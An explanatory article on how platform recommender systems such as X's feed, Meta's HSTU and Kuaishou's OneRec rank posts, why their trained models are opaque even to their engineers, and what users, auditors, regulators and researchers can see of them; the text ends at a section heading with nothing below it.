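# The opacity of recommender systems to their engineers and to outsiders, and how such systems can be overseen

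## How a platform feed is assembled, and who can see which part

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a much larger stock. Online shops use them to suggest products, and music services use them to fill playlists. The ones with the widest reach run the feeds of social media and video platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter). People post far more on these platforms in a day than anyone could look at, so the recommender system chooses the few dozen posts a person sees on opening the app. Early feeds listed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Most large platforms now open on a feed that ranks posts by how the person will probably respond to them, and much of it comes from accounts the person doesn't follow.

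Recommender systems shape what billions of people see, so regulators, researchers and users often want to know why a given post reached a given person. Nobody can answer that completely. The engineers who build the system can explain parts of it, and people outside the company can explain less. Opacity is a person's inability to find out how a system's inputs lead to its outputs, and it always depends on who is asking and what they have access to. It therefore helps to know the parts of a feed before asking who can see them.

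X's feed is the easiest to examine because X publishes much of its code. It is the only major social network to do so, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. That article appeared before X added its current ranking numbers to the release in August 2026. Other large platforms assemble their feeds in similar stages, under different names.

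### One request, stage by stage

When someone opens the For You feed on X, the app sends a request and the system builds a feed for that person on the spot. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer used AI to trace the August 2026 code, a few thousand posts enter the process, 50 remain after ranking and 35 reach the screen.

The process starts with retrieval. X holds too many posts to examine each one closely, so methods that need little computation first pick out candidates, which are unranked items that might appear in the feed. A component named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those by accounts the person follows. To find posts by other accounts, the system uses embeddings, learned lists of numbers that represent users or items inside a model. Training moves a user's embedding close to those of posts the user tends to respond to, and retrieval then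 searches for posts with nearby embeddings. Phoenix, X's main model, performs this search using a lasting representation of the user and a record of the user's recent activity.

An older method, SimClusters, sorts accounts into communities with shared interests. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline to its sources, and found that SimClusters grouped some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities. The release did not include a description of what each community represented. The same code drew on about 35 sources of posts by strangers. Retrieval gets less attention than ranking, but a post that no source retrieves cannot appear, however well it would have scored.

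Filtering comes next, and much of it follows plain rules. The system drops duplicates, posts the person has already seen, posts by accounts they have blocked or muted, and posts containing words they have muted. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), a Russian trade-press report on the August code (Antipov, 2026), adds a 48-hour limit on the age of posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, this limit varies with the source of the post. Programmers wrote these rules, and anyone who has the code can check them.

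After ranking, the system filters posts a second time, and this step is harder to check. It uses safety labels on each post, such as those for spam, malicious links and sexual content, to decide whether to show the post, put it behind a warning or drop it. The rules are stricter for authors the reader doesn't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that no longer apply once the reader follows the author. A post can therefore keep reaching its author's followers while it disappears from everyone else's recommendations, and the author may notice only that new readers have stopped arriving. The rules that act on the labels are public, but the basis for the labels is not always public, since some come from Grok, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code received Grok's judgments but contained no definition of "spam" or "low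 quality" as Grok applied them.

The ranking model runs between the two rounds of filtering and is trained to predict how a user will respond to each candidate. Platforms use "engagement" to mean the responses they record, such as likes, replies, shares and watching time. For every candidate, Phoenix estimates the probability that the person will like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, mute its author or report it, among other things. It also estimates quantities such as how many seconds the person will spend on the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty such predictions, whereas the model in the 2025 code made 15. Phoenix makes each candidate's predictions independently of the other candidates.

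The system then combines the predictions into a single score for each post and sorts by it, with several adjustments that change the final order. To stop one prolific account from filling the feed, it multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, the third by about 0.44 and the fourth by about 0.34, and the factor never falls below 0.25. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and does the same for replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. It may lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to see how people respond. It then makes neighbouring posts less alike, even if that means placing some lower-scoring posts above higher-scoring ones.

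The system adds advertisements last. The default method in the August code places them only beside posts it classes as safe for brands, and it can reorder ordinary posts to do this. Suggestions of accounts to follow go into the sixth slot. If the person refreshes the feed within three minutes, the system may skip retrieval and prediction and reuse the candidates it has just scored.

### The score as a weighted sum

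The step that combines the predictions is short enough to write on one line:

score = sum over responses of (ranking weight × predicted probability)

A ranking weight is a number the platform chooses to set how much one predicted response counts. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, gives the same form, a weighted combination of predictions. When the prediction is a quantity, such as seconds of viewing, the estimate takes the place of the probability. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the predictions, which are forecasts of what a user will do and can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgment of what each response is worth.

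X published its weights on 13 August 2026, and Antipov reported most of the values below within days. The figure for viewing time comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which gives the same weights as Antipov for likes, replies, copied links and reports. Li and Gao independently give a weight of 5 for replies.

| Predicted response | Ranking weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share the post | 20 |
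| Reply, quote, or sending the post in a private message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Ordinary share | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an outside link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking the post "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

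The weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes and reports it has already received. Readers of the release soon confused the two, dividing 234 by 0.5 and announcing that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct this. According to X, the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so without a very large weight it would hardly affect the score.

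An example with three possible responses from one viewer shows the arithmetic, using X's weights from August 2026 and invented probabilities. Post A is something people tend to like and scroll past. The model gives it a 10% chance of a like, a 0.2% chance of a reply and a 0.001% chance of a report. Post B is more contentious, with a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report.

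| | Like (weight 0.5) | Reply (weight 5) | Report (weight −234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.0500 | 0.002 × 5 = 0.0100 | 0.00001 × −234 = −0.0023 | 0.0577 |
| Post B | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0250 | 0.010 × 5 = 0.0500 | 0.0001 × −234 = −0.0234 | 0.0516 |
| Post B, if the predicted reply rises to 0.012 | 0.0250 | 0.012 × 5 = 0.0600 | −0.0234 | 0.0616 |

Post A ranks first, but B would overtake it if the predicted chance of a reply to B rose from 1% to above about 1.12%. Lowering the predicted chance of a report on B by three in 100,000 would also put B ahead. The order depends on whether the model puts this viewer's chance of replying to B at 1% or 1.2%, and nobody looking at the two posts could say with confidence which is right.

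The adjustments after the sum can also reverse the order, but they are easy to follow. If A comes from a stranger and B is an original post from an account the viewer follows, A's score falls to 0.75 × 0.0577, or 0.0432, and B ranks above A with its first set of predictions.

Because the formula only adds, a higher predicted chance of one response can make up for a lower chance of another at a fixed rate. Ten percentage points on the predicted chance of a like add as much to a post's score as one percentage point on the predicted chance of a reply. Li and Gao call this property "engagement fungibility" and argue that it favours posts that draw quick reactions, since a high chance of a like can make up for a low chance of a reply. The rate is a choice that anyone can read and object to.

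However, platforms tend to change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted about the company's 2023 release. X's weight for a reply was 13.5 in 2023 and 5 in August 2026. Mick, a user who reads each new version of the code with an AI model's help, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* around the start of December 2026 that a like now counted for 0.708 and "not interested" for −55.72, with reports still at −234. With a like at 0.708, and if the reply weight is still 5, post A scores 0.0785 and the improved post B only 0.0720, so B no longer overtakes A. Weights can also vary within a single version: in the August code, a reply counts for 20 instead of 5 on an original post whose author and viewer follow each other.

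Even so, changing the weights may matter less than the attention it gets would suggest. Li and Gao simulated X's 2023 ranking system using posts about the 2024 US election, then lowered the reply weight to its 2026 value and set the quote weight equal to it. The order of posts hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between the old and new orders, where 1 would mean no change. Their simulated model is not X's own, and even with a correlation that high, close neighbours like A and B could swap places. But the result suggests that which posts rank highest depends mostly on the predictions.

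Outsiders cannot look up the predictions, which come from the ranking model's parameters. Unlike the ranking weights, which people choose, these parameters are numbers set by training. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the August release, lists Phoenix's design among the things X published and its trained parameters among those X withheld. An anonymous inventory is thin evidence on its own, but it fits Bekavac and Mayer's finding that the ranking models were also missing from the 2025 code. A reader of the release can therefore see that a predicted reply is worth 5, but not why the model predicts that a particular person will reply. Even if X published the parameters, nobody could read the reason from them the way one reads a rule.

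### Three sources of opacity

The gap between the weights and the predictions fits a distinction that the sociologist Jenna Burrell drew in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). Burrell separated three reasons why people cannot understand an algorithm's decisions: secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and the scale and character of machine learning. These reasons affect different people and call for different remedies.

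Secrecy means that someone who could disclose something chooses not to. A platform may want to keep its methods from competitors, or its spam thresholds from spammers. According to *What's missing*, X's August release leaves out the prompts of the system that labels posts, replaces several severity cut-offs with a dummy value and omits the advertising auction. Some of this may be reasonable, but as Bekavac and Mayer point out, outsiders cannot tell from the release whether a given omission protects the service or only the company. Disclosing an item removes this kind of opacity for that item.

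Most people on X lack the technical skill to read any of its code, even after it is disclosed. The 2025 repository that Bekavac and Mayer examined has roughly 615,000 lines, mostly in the programming languages Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services. The people who repeated the story of the 468 likes had public weights and correct arithmetic, but they did not know what the weights multiplied. Experts can help by reading the code on the public's behalf, and platforms can help by writing clear notes.

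Both of these kinds of opacity affect outsiders far more than engineers. An engineer on X's ranking team has the code, the current weights and the training to read them, but shares with everyone else the opacity that comes from machine learning. The model estimates that this viewer has a 1.2% chance of replying to post B by using a very large number of parameters, which training adjusted to fit a very large number of past responses. No one at the company wrote a rule for that estimate, and the parameters work together in ways that do not match the steps of human reasoning. An engineer can rerun the model and get the same figure, but explaining why the model produces it is a research problem, and engineers learn more about it from experiments than from reading the code and weights.

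All three kinds of opacity can affect the same part of a system, as they do with Grok's label "low quality". The prompt that produces the label is secret from outsiders. Most people given the prompt would not know how a language model's instructions relate to its output. Even a specialist with the prompt and the model would struggle to say why one borderline post got the label and a similar one did not. An outsider who wins a long fight for disclosure therefore ends up, at best, where the engineer started. That is still much better than the outsider's earlier position, because an engineer can run the system, change one thing and see what happens, which a reader of published code cannot do.

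### Who can see what

Five kinds of people commonly try to find out how a feed works, and their access to it differs greatly. A user sees only their own finished feed, not how it was assembled. X has begun to give users slightly more information. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a tool released in August 2026 lets users check their content for restrictions. Antipov describes the tool as a pilot for a random group of accounts at least a year old, whose owners can download a summary of the labels that may have limited their reach over the past month.

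Engineers have direct access to almost everything, including logs and A/B test results, which never appear in published code. The logs record what the system showed to whom and how people responded. A/B tests give randomly chosen users a changed version of the system and compare them with the rest. These tests also limit what outsiders can learn from published weights. In the 2025 code, the weights in use could differ between experimental groups, so two people opening X at the same moment might have had their feeds ranked with different weights.

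The remaining three depend on what the platform hands over. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, gives their requests some legal backing. It requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly audit by an outside firm and to give that firm access to their data. Regulators can demand data and an explanation of how the recommender system works. Independent researchers can apply for non-public data if a regulator approves them and their project, which makes them "vetted researchers" under the law. Without that approval, they mostly study feeds from outside. Some use simulated accounts, run by software that records what the platform recommends. Others use data donation, in which real users share a record of what they saw. Bekavac and Mayer note that the DSA neither mentions nor excludes source code, so it is uncertain whether researchers can get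 it through the law.

People who have a right to request data from a platform may not receive it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. The table below shows what each person can see or request at a very large platform in the European Union. "On request" means that the platform still has to supply the material.

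| | One person's feed | Code | Model parameters | Logs | Experiment results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Own feed only | Published parts, if any | No | Own data, on request | No |
| Engineer | Yes, within the company's privacy rules | Yes | Yes, but without the reasons behind a prediction | Yes, within the company's privacy rules | Yes |
| Hired auditor | On request, for the audit | On request, for the audit | On request, for the audit | On request, for the audit | On request, for the audit |
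| Regulator | On request, with legal force | On request, with legal force | On request, with legal force | On request, with legal force | On request, with legal force |
| Independent researcher | Through simulated accounts or data donation | Published parts; legal claim to the rest uncertain | Rarely published; legal claim uncertain | On request, if vetted | On request, if vetted |

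## Why a trained ranking model cannot be read like a rulebook

A rule such as the 48-hour limit on the age of posts makes sense on its own, and a programmer can change it without touching anything else. The effect of a parameter in the ranking model depends on the parameters around it. Very different sets of parameters can also produce exactly the same predictions, even in a model small enough to work out by hand.

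### Coordinates with no fixed meaning

Matrix factorisation is an older and much simpler way to recommend things. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, which records who watched or liked what. Each user and each item gets an embedding. An item's score for a user is the dot product of their embeddings, calculated by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Training finds embeddings that bring these scores close to the entries in the table.

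Suppose a user has the embedding (2, 1), film P has (1, 0) and film Q has (0, 1.5). Film P scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and film Q scores 2 × 0 + 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. Rotating all three embeddings by 45 degrees changes every coordinate but leaves both scores the same. The scores therefore cannot justify labelling the first coordinate "comedy" and the second "suspense", or concluding from those labels that the user likes comedy twice as much as suspense and that film P is pure comedy.

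| | Before rotation | After rotation by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| User | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |
| Film P | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Film Q | (0, 1.5) | (−1.06, 1.06) |
| Score of film P | 2 | 0.71 × 0.71 + 2.12 × 0.71 = 2 |
| Score of film Q | 1.5 | 0.71 × (−1.06) + 2.12 × 1.06 = 1.5 |

(The products in the last column are exact before rounding.) Film P now looks like an even mix of comedy and suspense, and film Q seems to have a negative amount of comedy, which has no clear meaning. Both versions give each person the same recommendations, so nothing in the data favors one version over the other. An axis may happen to line up with something like comedy, but the method doesn't ensure that it will.

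Deep networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of calculation, keep only part of this freedom. Between layers, a network usually applies a fixed non-linear function to each coordinate separately. A rotation would mix the coordinates before the function acts on them, which would change the output. Swapping two coordinates along with the parameters attached to them would not. Where two embeddings are used only in a dot product with each other, they can still be rotated together in any way without changing the result. According to xAI, Phoenix compares the user's embedding with those of posts this way in X's retrieval, so X would retrieve the same posts if it rotated all of those embeddings together.

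Even when rotating a network's axes would change its calculations, that doesn't make the network readable. Training sets the axes to improve prediction, and nothing in that process requires them to match human ideas.

### Similarity can be arbitrary too

Rotation doesn't change the angles or distances between embeddings, so an engineer might ignore the axes and look at which items lie close together. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024), a paper by Netflix researchers, shows that this measure can also mislead. The paper studies matrix factorisation, chosen because its solutions can be written down exactly, and finds that some training methods leave the axes free to stretch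 as well as rotate.

If we add a film R at (1, 1) to the example, its score for the user is 3 and its cosine similarity to film P is 0.71. We can then multiply the first coordinate of every film by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3. The changes cancel in the dot product, so P and R keep their scores of 2 and 3, but their similarity rises to 0.95. If we had instead divided the films' first coordinates by 3 and multiplied the users', the similarity would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.32. Two engineers with equally good models could therefore disagree about whether the films are alike without either having made a mistake.

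Whether stretching the embeddings can change their similarities without changing the predictions depends on regularisation, a penalty on large numbers meant to keep the model from memorising its training data. If the penalty applies only to the product of user and item embeddings, stretching them leaves the penalty unchanged and the similarities are arbitrary. In an extreme case, one permitted stretch makes every item similar only to itself. If the penalty applies to the user and item embeddings separately, the similarities are unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best ones. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, reasonable choices of stretch greatly changed which items appeared to belong together, without changing the predictions.

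Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect deep models to have similar or larger problems, because engineers often combine several kinds of regularisation and may apply different kinds to different layers.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the mathematics but attributes the arbitrariness to letting embedding lengths vary during training. If training holds every item's embedding to length 1 throughout, no axis can be stretched without breaking that condition, so the arbitrariness never arises. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 after training is too late, because the accidental stretch has already changed their directions. The paper concedes that the warning applies to recommenders trained on plain dot products, and to deep networks whose layers each impose their own scaling. An engineer who wants trustworthy similarities therefore has to plan for them before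 training. Even then, the engineer can see that two posts are close but not what they have in common.

### Inputs that work in combination

The ranking score is a sum of separate contributions, but the model that makes the predictions relies heavily on feature interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

Suppose a model predicts a 4% chance that a user will reply to a football post on the day of a match, and a 1% chance if the post is about something else or there is no match. Changing the subject or taking away the match removes the whole rise of three percentage points, so there is no right answer to how much of the rise the subject accounts for. A person can describe this case in a sentence, but a model with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs of inputs, and a neural network can also use combinations of three or more.

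Models of this kind have been the industry's standard for about a decade. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which presents Meta's newer models, describes the older ones as using thousands of inputs, many of which engineers designed by hand. One example is how often a user has clicked on items about a given topic. An engineer can look up that number, understand it, and fix it if it is wrong. The difficulty starts when the network combines these inputs in layer after layer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls it "extremely hard" to decipher how deep recommenders reach their predictions.

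Other inputs are identifiers, such as the number of a particular user, post or author. An identifier carries no information in itself, so the model stores an embedding for each one in a table, and training sets the values. Zhai and colleagues calculate that a table of 10 billion identifiers with 512 numbers each would take 60 terabytes during training, including the extra values that training has to keep. An engineer who looked up one post in such a table would find 512 numbers that have no meaning apart from the layers that use them.

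At X, different posts can share a row of the table. Phoenix finds its embeddings by hashing, which turns an identifier into a row number, and unrelated identifiers can get the same number. Phoenix therefore uses several hash functions to look up several rows for each identifier, so two posts are unlikely to share all of them. Sharing rows saves memory, but training on one post can then change numbers that another post also uses.

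### From hand-made inputs to histories of actions

Since about 2024, large platforms have been replacing many of their hand-made inputs with the raw record of what each user did. The new models are transformers, the type of network behind language models, but they process sequences of posts and responses instead of words.

Meta's version is called HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Units). It arranges a user's history chronologically, alternating items with the user's actions, so a video is followed by the like it got, and the next video by a skip. Slowly changing facts, such as the user's language or the creators they follow, go into the same sequence. To rank a candidate, the system places it at the end of the sequence, and the model predicts how the user would respond to it.

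Each layer compares every entry in the sequence with the earlier ones and computes an attention score for each pair. It then builds a new vector for the entry by adding up information from the earlier entries, weighted by those scores. Most transformers make the attention scores for an entry add up to 1. HSTU doesn't, because the number of related items in a history helps predict what the person wants. Someone who has watched thirty cooking videos probably wants another more than someone who has watched one, and a fixed total would hide that difference. The layer then multiplies the result, coordinate by coordinate, by another vector computed from the entry itself, which is how HSTU lets inputs interact. The next layer repeats these steps with the new vectors.

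Zhai and colleagues tested models with up to 24 layers and histories of up to 8,192 entries. The longest histories contain about 33.6 million pairs of entries, and each layer computes at least one attention score per pair for each user. The largest models had 1.5 trillion parameters. Most of these must be in the embedding tables, since 24 layers of the width used would need well under a billion parameters.

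This design doesn't include the hand-made click rate for a topic. The model can compute something equivalent from the history, but it doesn't store the result under a name. There is good evidence that it does recover such information. When the researchers restricted one of Meta's older models to the inputs that HSTU uses, its predictions got worse, while HSTU with the same inputs beat the older model with its full set. The knowledge that engineers used to write into named inputs is now spread over the parameters, so an engineer who wants to know what the model has inferred about a user's taste for cooking videos has to search for it.

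Meta has since lengthened the histories. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 18 layers and histories of 16,000 events, which serves billions of users. To save computation, the model relates each entry to only selected parts of the history. It also adds the embedding of an item to that of the user's action on it, so that a video and the user's like of it become one vector. The paper lists Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok), Alibaba, Xiaohongshu and LinkedIn among the companies that have adopted sequence models. Some inputs are still readable. In the paper's general design, the model receives the user's country and language, and can receive an item's click rate.

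Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with some 400 million daily users, made a larger change by merging retrieval and ranking into a single model, OneRec, which *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes. OneRec generates the code of a video to recommend, much as a language model generates a word, instead of scoring a list of candidates. To create the codes, a model that handles both images and text processes each video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and five of its frames. Further training gives similar representations to videos that the same people watch. A clustering procedure then assigns each video a code of three numbers, which place it in a broad group and then in successively narrower ones. Each number has 8,192 possible values, so there are about 550 billion possible codes, far more than there are videos.

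People can partly interpret these codes by watching a sample of the videos in a group and seeing what they have in common. But nobody defined the groups, and because the method uses data on who watches what, a group may reflect a shared audience rather than a shared subject.

OneRec's representation of the user is harder to trace. The model takes in the user's age and gender, their last 20 videos, 256 videos that got a strong positive response from them, and a lifetime history of up to 100,000 videos. The lifetime history is too long to process directly, so the system groups similar videos, represents each group by a typical member, and compresses the result into 128 vectors. As a result, a video that someone watched three years ago may not appear separately in the model's input.

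Kuaishou's engineers thought hand-set ranking weights like X's were inaccurate and varied too little between users, so they trained a neural network to combine the predicted responses into a single score personalized to each user. They still choose how much each response counts when training that network, but nobody can look up how much a like counts in a particular user's feed. OneRec learns from the scores by reinforcement learning, which means it generates recommendations, receives a reward for each and adjusts its parameters to increase the reward.

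Changing what such a system does also differs from editing a rule, and OneRec's engineers did it by adjusting the rewards used in training. Without intervention, OneRec showed many more videos from accounts that mass-produce recycled clips. The engineers cut the reward for those videos once they exceeded a chosen share, which reduced their exposure by 9.59%. They also had to add a reward for generating codes that belonged to real videos, because fewer than half did after the first round of reinforcement learning. The added reward raised that share to 95%.

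X's Phoenix is closer to HSTU. Since first releasing its code in January 2026, xAI has claimed to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb, and to rely on the transformer to learn what is relevant from each user's engagement history. This claim applies to how the system judges relevance, and the system still has hand-written filters and adjustments for repeated authors. The May 2026 version also fetches engagement counts and a mutual-follow score with each candidate, but xAI doesn't specify whether these reach the model or only the steps around it.

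The same version included a small trained Phoenix model that anyone can run. It has two layers and embeddings of 256 numbers, and the download is about 3 gigabytes. According to *Phoenix*, the notes that accompany the model's code, the design is representative of the one X uses internally, apart from optimisations for scale. Outsiders can therefore inspect the small model as an engineer would, but they can learn no more from its parameters than X's engineers can from those of the full model.

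| Model | Size | User history |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, HSTU (2024) | Up to 1.5 trillion parameters, 24 layers | Up to 8,192 entries |
| Kuaishou, OneRec (2025) | 15 million to 2.6 billion parameters | Up to 100,000 videos, compressed |
| Kuaishou, OneRec-V2 (2025) | 1 billion parameters in use, up to 8 billion in tests | About 3,000 entries |
| Meta, successor to HSTU (2026) | 18 layers | 16,000 events |
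| X, small public Phoenix (2026) | 2 layers, embeddings of 256 numbers | 128 actions by default in the published code |

The figures for OneRec-V2 come from *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). The default history length for Phoenix comes from a summary of the code on the website SkillsMP, and X may well use a longer history in production. The parameter counts are not directly comparable, because Meta's includes the embedding tables and Kuaishou's seems to cover only the network.

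*SequenceO1* (2026) presents a way to rank with 100,000 past events in one model, without first shortening the history or selecting the parts that look relevant. Histories this long are still unusual. Most recommenders that generate their results use fewer than 10,000 items, according to *GEMs* (2026), which proposes a way to process more. With a model like *SequenceO1*, an engineer would no longer have to ask what an earlier stage had discarded, but each prediction would have many more possible causes.

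### What language models add

Phoenix's transformer code comes from Grok-1, an early version of Grok, but Phoenix is trained on user actions to predict user actions. Language models in these systems instead process the content of posts. At X, they help label posts for spam, subject and policy breaches. At Kuaishou, a model of this family helps create the codes that OneRec generates.

A language model can assess a post before anyone has responded to it, when a model trained on engagement has little data to use. It also labels posts in ordinary words, so anyone can compare the label "spam" with a post and disagree with it, which nobody can do with a single coordinate of an embedding.

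But the label comes from a second opaque model, which the engineers who run the ranking may understand less well than their own. Kuaishou uses a ready-made model with 8 billion parameters, three times as many as the largest OneRec in the 2025 report. It was trained on general text and images that Kuaishou did not choose. When a label is wrong, the later stages still use it as if it were correct, and an engineer who traces a bad recommendation back to the label then has to investigate the model that produced it.

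A post's content is also only a small part of what predicts a response, so even a perfect description of a post would leave out most of what the system uses to recommend it. In one of Meta's tests, a version of the new model that used only the content of items placed the right item among its top 100 suggestions 11.6% of the time, compared with 35.6% for a version that used only records of which items users had interacted with.

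Researchers have also tried using language models to rank items, by giving them a user's history as text and asking what the person would like next. On MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings, such models had not yet beaten methods based on users' behaviour when Zhai and colleagues reviewed this work in early 2024. Language models have improved a great deal since then. Such a model could generate an explanation of its ranking in plain sentences, but the explanation might not describe what produced the ranking. Other tools for explaining recommendations have the same problem.

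### Would a simpler model do nearly as well?

Platforms choose which models to use, so much of this opacity would be unnecessary if a model that people can read predicted almost as well.

Some recommenders are readable. In the matrix factorisation that Steck and colleagues studied, a user's embedding is the sum of contributions from the items the user has consumed. Suppose the user at (2, 1) has watched two films, one contributing (1.5, 0) and the other (0.5, 1). Film P's score of 2 then splits exactly into 1.5 from the first film and 0.5 from the second. Rotating or stretching the embeddings changes neither figure, so "We suggested this mostly because you watched that" would be a true account of the score. However, such a model ignores the order of events and cannot represent interactions, such as a user replying to football posts only on match days.

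The closest evidence on how much a large platform would lose by using a simpler model is Meta's comparison of HSTU with the models it replaced. With little computing power, the older models could perform better than HSTU because of their hand-made inputs. As Meta added computing power, the older models stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters, while HSTU continued to improve. The case for simplicity is therefore strongest for a small service. At Meta's scale, HSTU reduced the error in predicting the main form of engagement by 2.7%, on a measure that compares a model with always guessing the average. Many people would consider that a small difference, but engagement rose by 12.4% in a live test, a gain that any company dependent on advertising would be reluctant to give up.

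OneRec's results, however, show that a new and more complicated design does not automatically predict better. On its own, OneRec roughly matched Kuaishou's old pipeline. Time spent in the app rose by 0.01% on the main app and 0.06% on its lighter version, while likes, follows and comments fell by between 1.5% and 3%. The gains in time spent reached 0.54% and 1.24% only once a separate model picked the best of OneRec's suggestions.

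Neither company tested a model that a person could read. Meta's older models were deep networks with thousands of inputs, and Kuaishou's old pipeline also relied on neural ranking models. A readable model might trail HSTU by more than Meta's older models did or, on some tasks, by less. There is a sign of a trade-off between accuracy and readability even within matrix factorisation. Steck and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, the kind of regularisation that leaves similarities arbitrary gave better predictions than the kind that makes them unique.

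How much a readable model gives up also depends on what one counts as a loss. These figures measure how well a model predicts or increases engagement, which is the platform's aim but only sometimes the user's. When Kuaishou's engineers rewarded OneRec purely for the predicted chance that people would watch a video, watching time rose by 5.2% in one test while the number of videos viewed fell by 15.1%. They warned that a gain in watching time alone need not mean better recommendations. A readable model that lost some engagement would certainly cost the platform money but might leave its users little worse off.

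## What engineers learn from experiments, and what still surprises them

Engineers cannot read the reasons for a recommendation from a model's parameters, so they learn how their system behaves mainly by changing something and measuring what happens. They can often tell very precisely how a change affects the average user, but finding out why is much harder. Large platforms have published results they could not explain and have taken months to trace faults they introduced themselves.

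### From old records to live users

Engineers usually test a new ranking model offline first. They train it on past records, leaving out the most recent ones, and then check how well it predicts those. A common measure is AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen item that someone clicked above a randomly chosen one that they ignored. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

Offline tests take few resources and put no user at risk, but the records contain responses only to what the old system showed. If the new model recommends a video that the old one never showed a user, the records hold no evidence on whether that user would have liked it. The size of an offline gain can also be a poor guide to the size of the live one. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a paper from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reports tests of updating a model continually instead of training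 it once. On a public set of advertising data, updates every half hour raised AUC from 79.43% to 79.80%. In a live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, continual updating improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. The models and data differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an engineer who had seen only the offline result would hardly have expected such a large live gain.

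The live comparison was an A/B test, which usually runs for days or weeks. Users are assigned a version at random, so if the two groups' averages differ by too much to be luck, the change caused the difference. Engineers can therefore establish that a change caused an effect even when they can't follow how the system works.

An A/B test normally measures one change. A hundred changes that each look harmless may still have a significant effect together, so platforms sometimes keep a holdout group, whose members stay on an older or simpler version for months or years. Engineers also watch dashboards, which chart totals such as views, reports and time spent. A dashboard can reveal a sudden jump within hours, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the jump came from new code or from an outside event such as a war.

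### What an average leaves out

Suppose a platform tries a new ranking model on a million users and compares them with another million. People spend an average of 60 minutes a day in the app, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. Chance alone would typically move the difference between the two groups' averages by about five seconds (the standard error, 60 × √(2/1,000,000) minutes). If the new model adds 18 seconds a day, the engineers can be confident the gain is real.

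Now suppose the model also upsets one user in a thousand, perhaps people recovering from an eating disorder, who respond by spending three minutes less in the app. This lowers the average by about a fifth of a second, too little to notice. Looking at these users separately doesn't help much. With only 1,000 of them in each group, the standard error is 2.7 minutes, so a fall of three minutes could easily be chance. The engineers would also have to know who these people are, and inferring users' illnesses creates a privacy problem. If the upsetting posts instead hold people's attention, the harm will appear as extra time spent, and the engineers will count it as a success.

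Slow effects are also hard to see, because a three-week test can't show what a feed does to someone's habits or trust over two years. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists both the long-term outcomes of recommenders and their causal effects among the field's open problems. Several of its authors worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, so this assessment comes partly from inside the industry. They note that long-term outcomes are difficult for recommenders even where the company has a strong commercial reason to care, as in subscription services, which lose money when people leave.

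Users in the two groups also affect each other, which distorts the comparison. If a new model makes people reply more, some of those replies go to people on the old version, who then reply back. Activity rises in both groups, so the difference between them understates the effect. Some effects don't occur until the platform releases the change to everyone. For example, a creator has no reason to post differently while 99% of their audience is on the old version.

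A new model changes billions of predictions at once. An experiment can clearly show that together these changes raised watching time, but not which of them mattered or what people were responding to.

### Twitter's unexplained result

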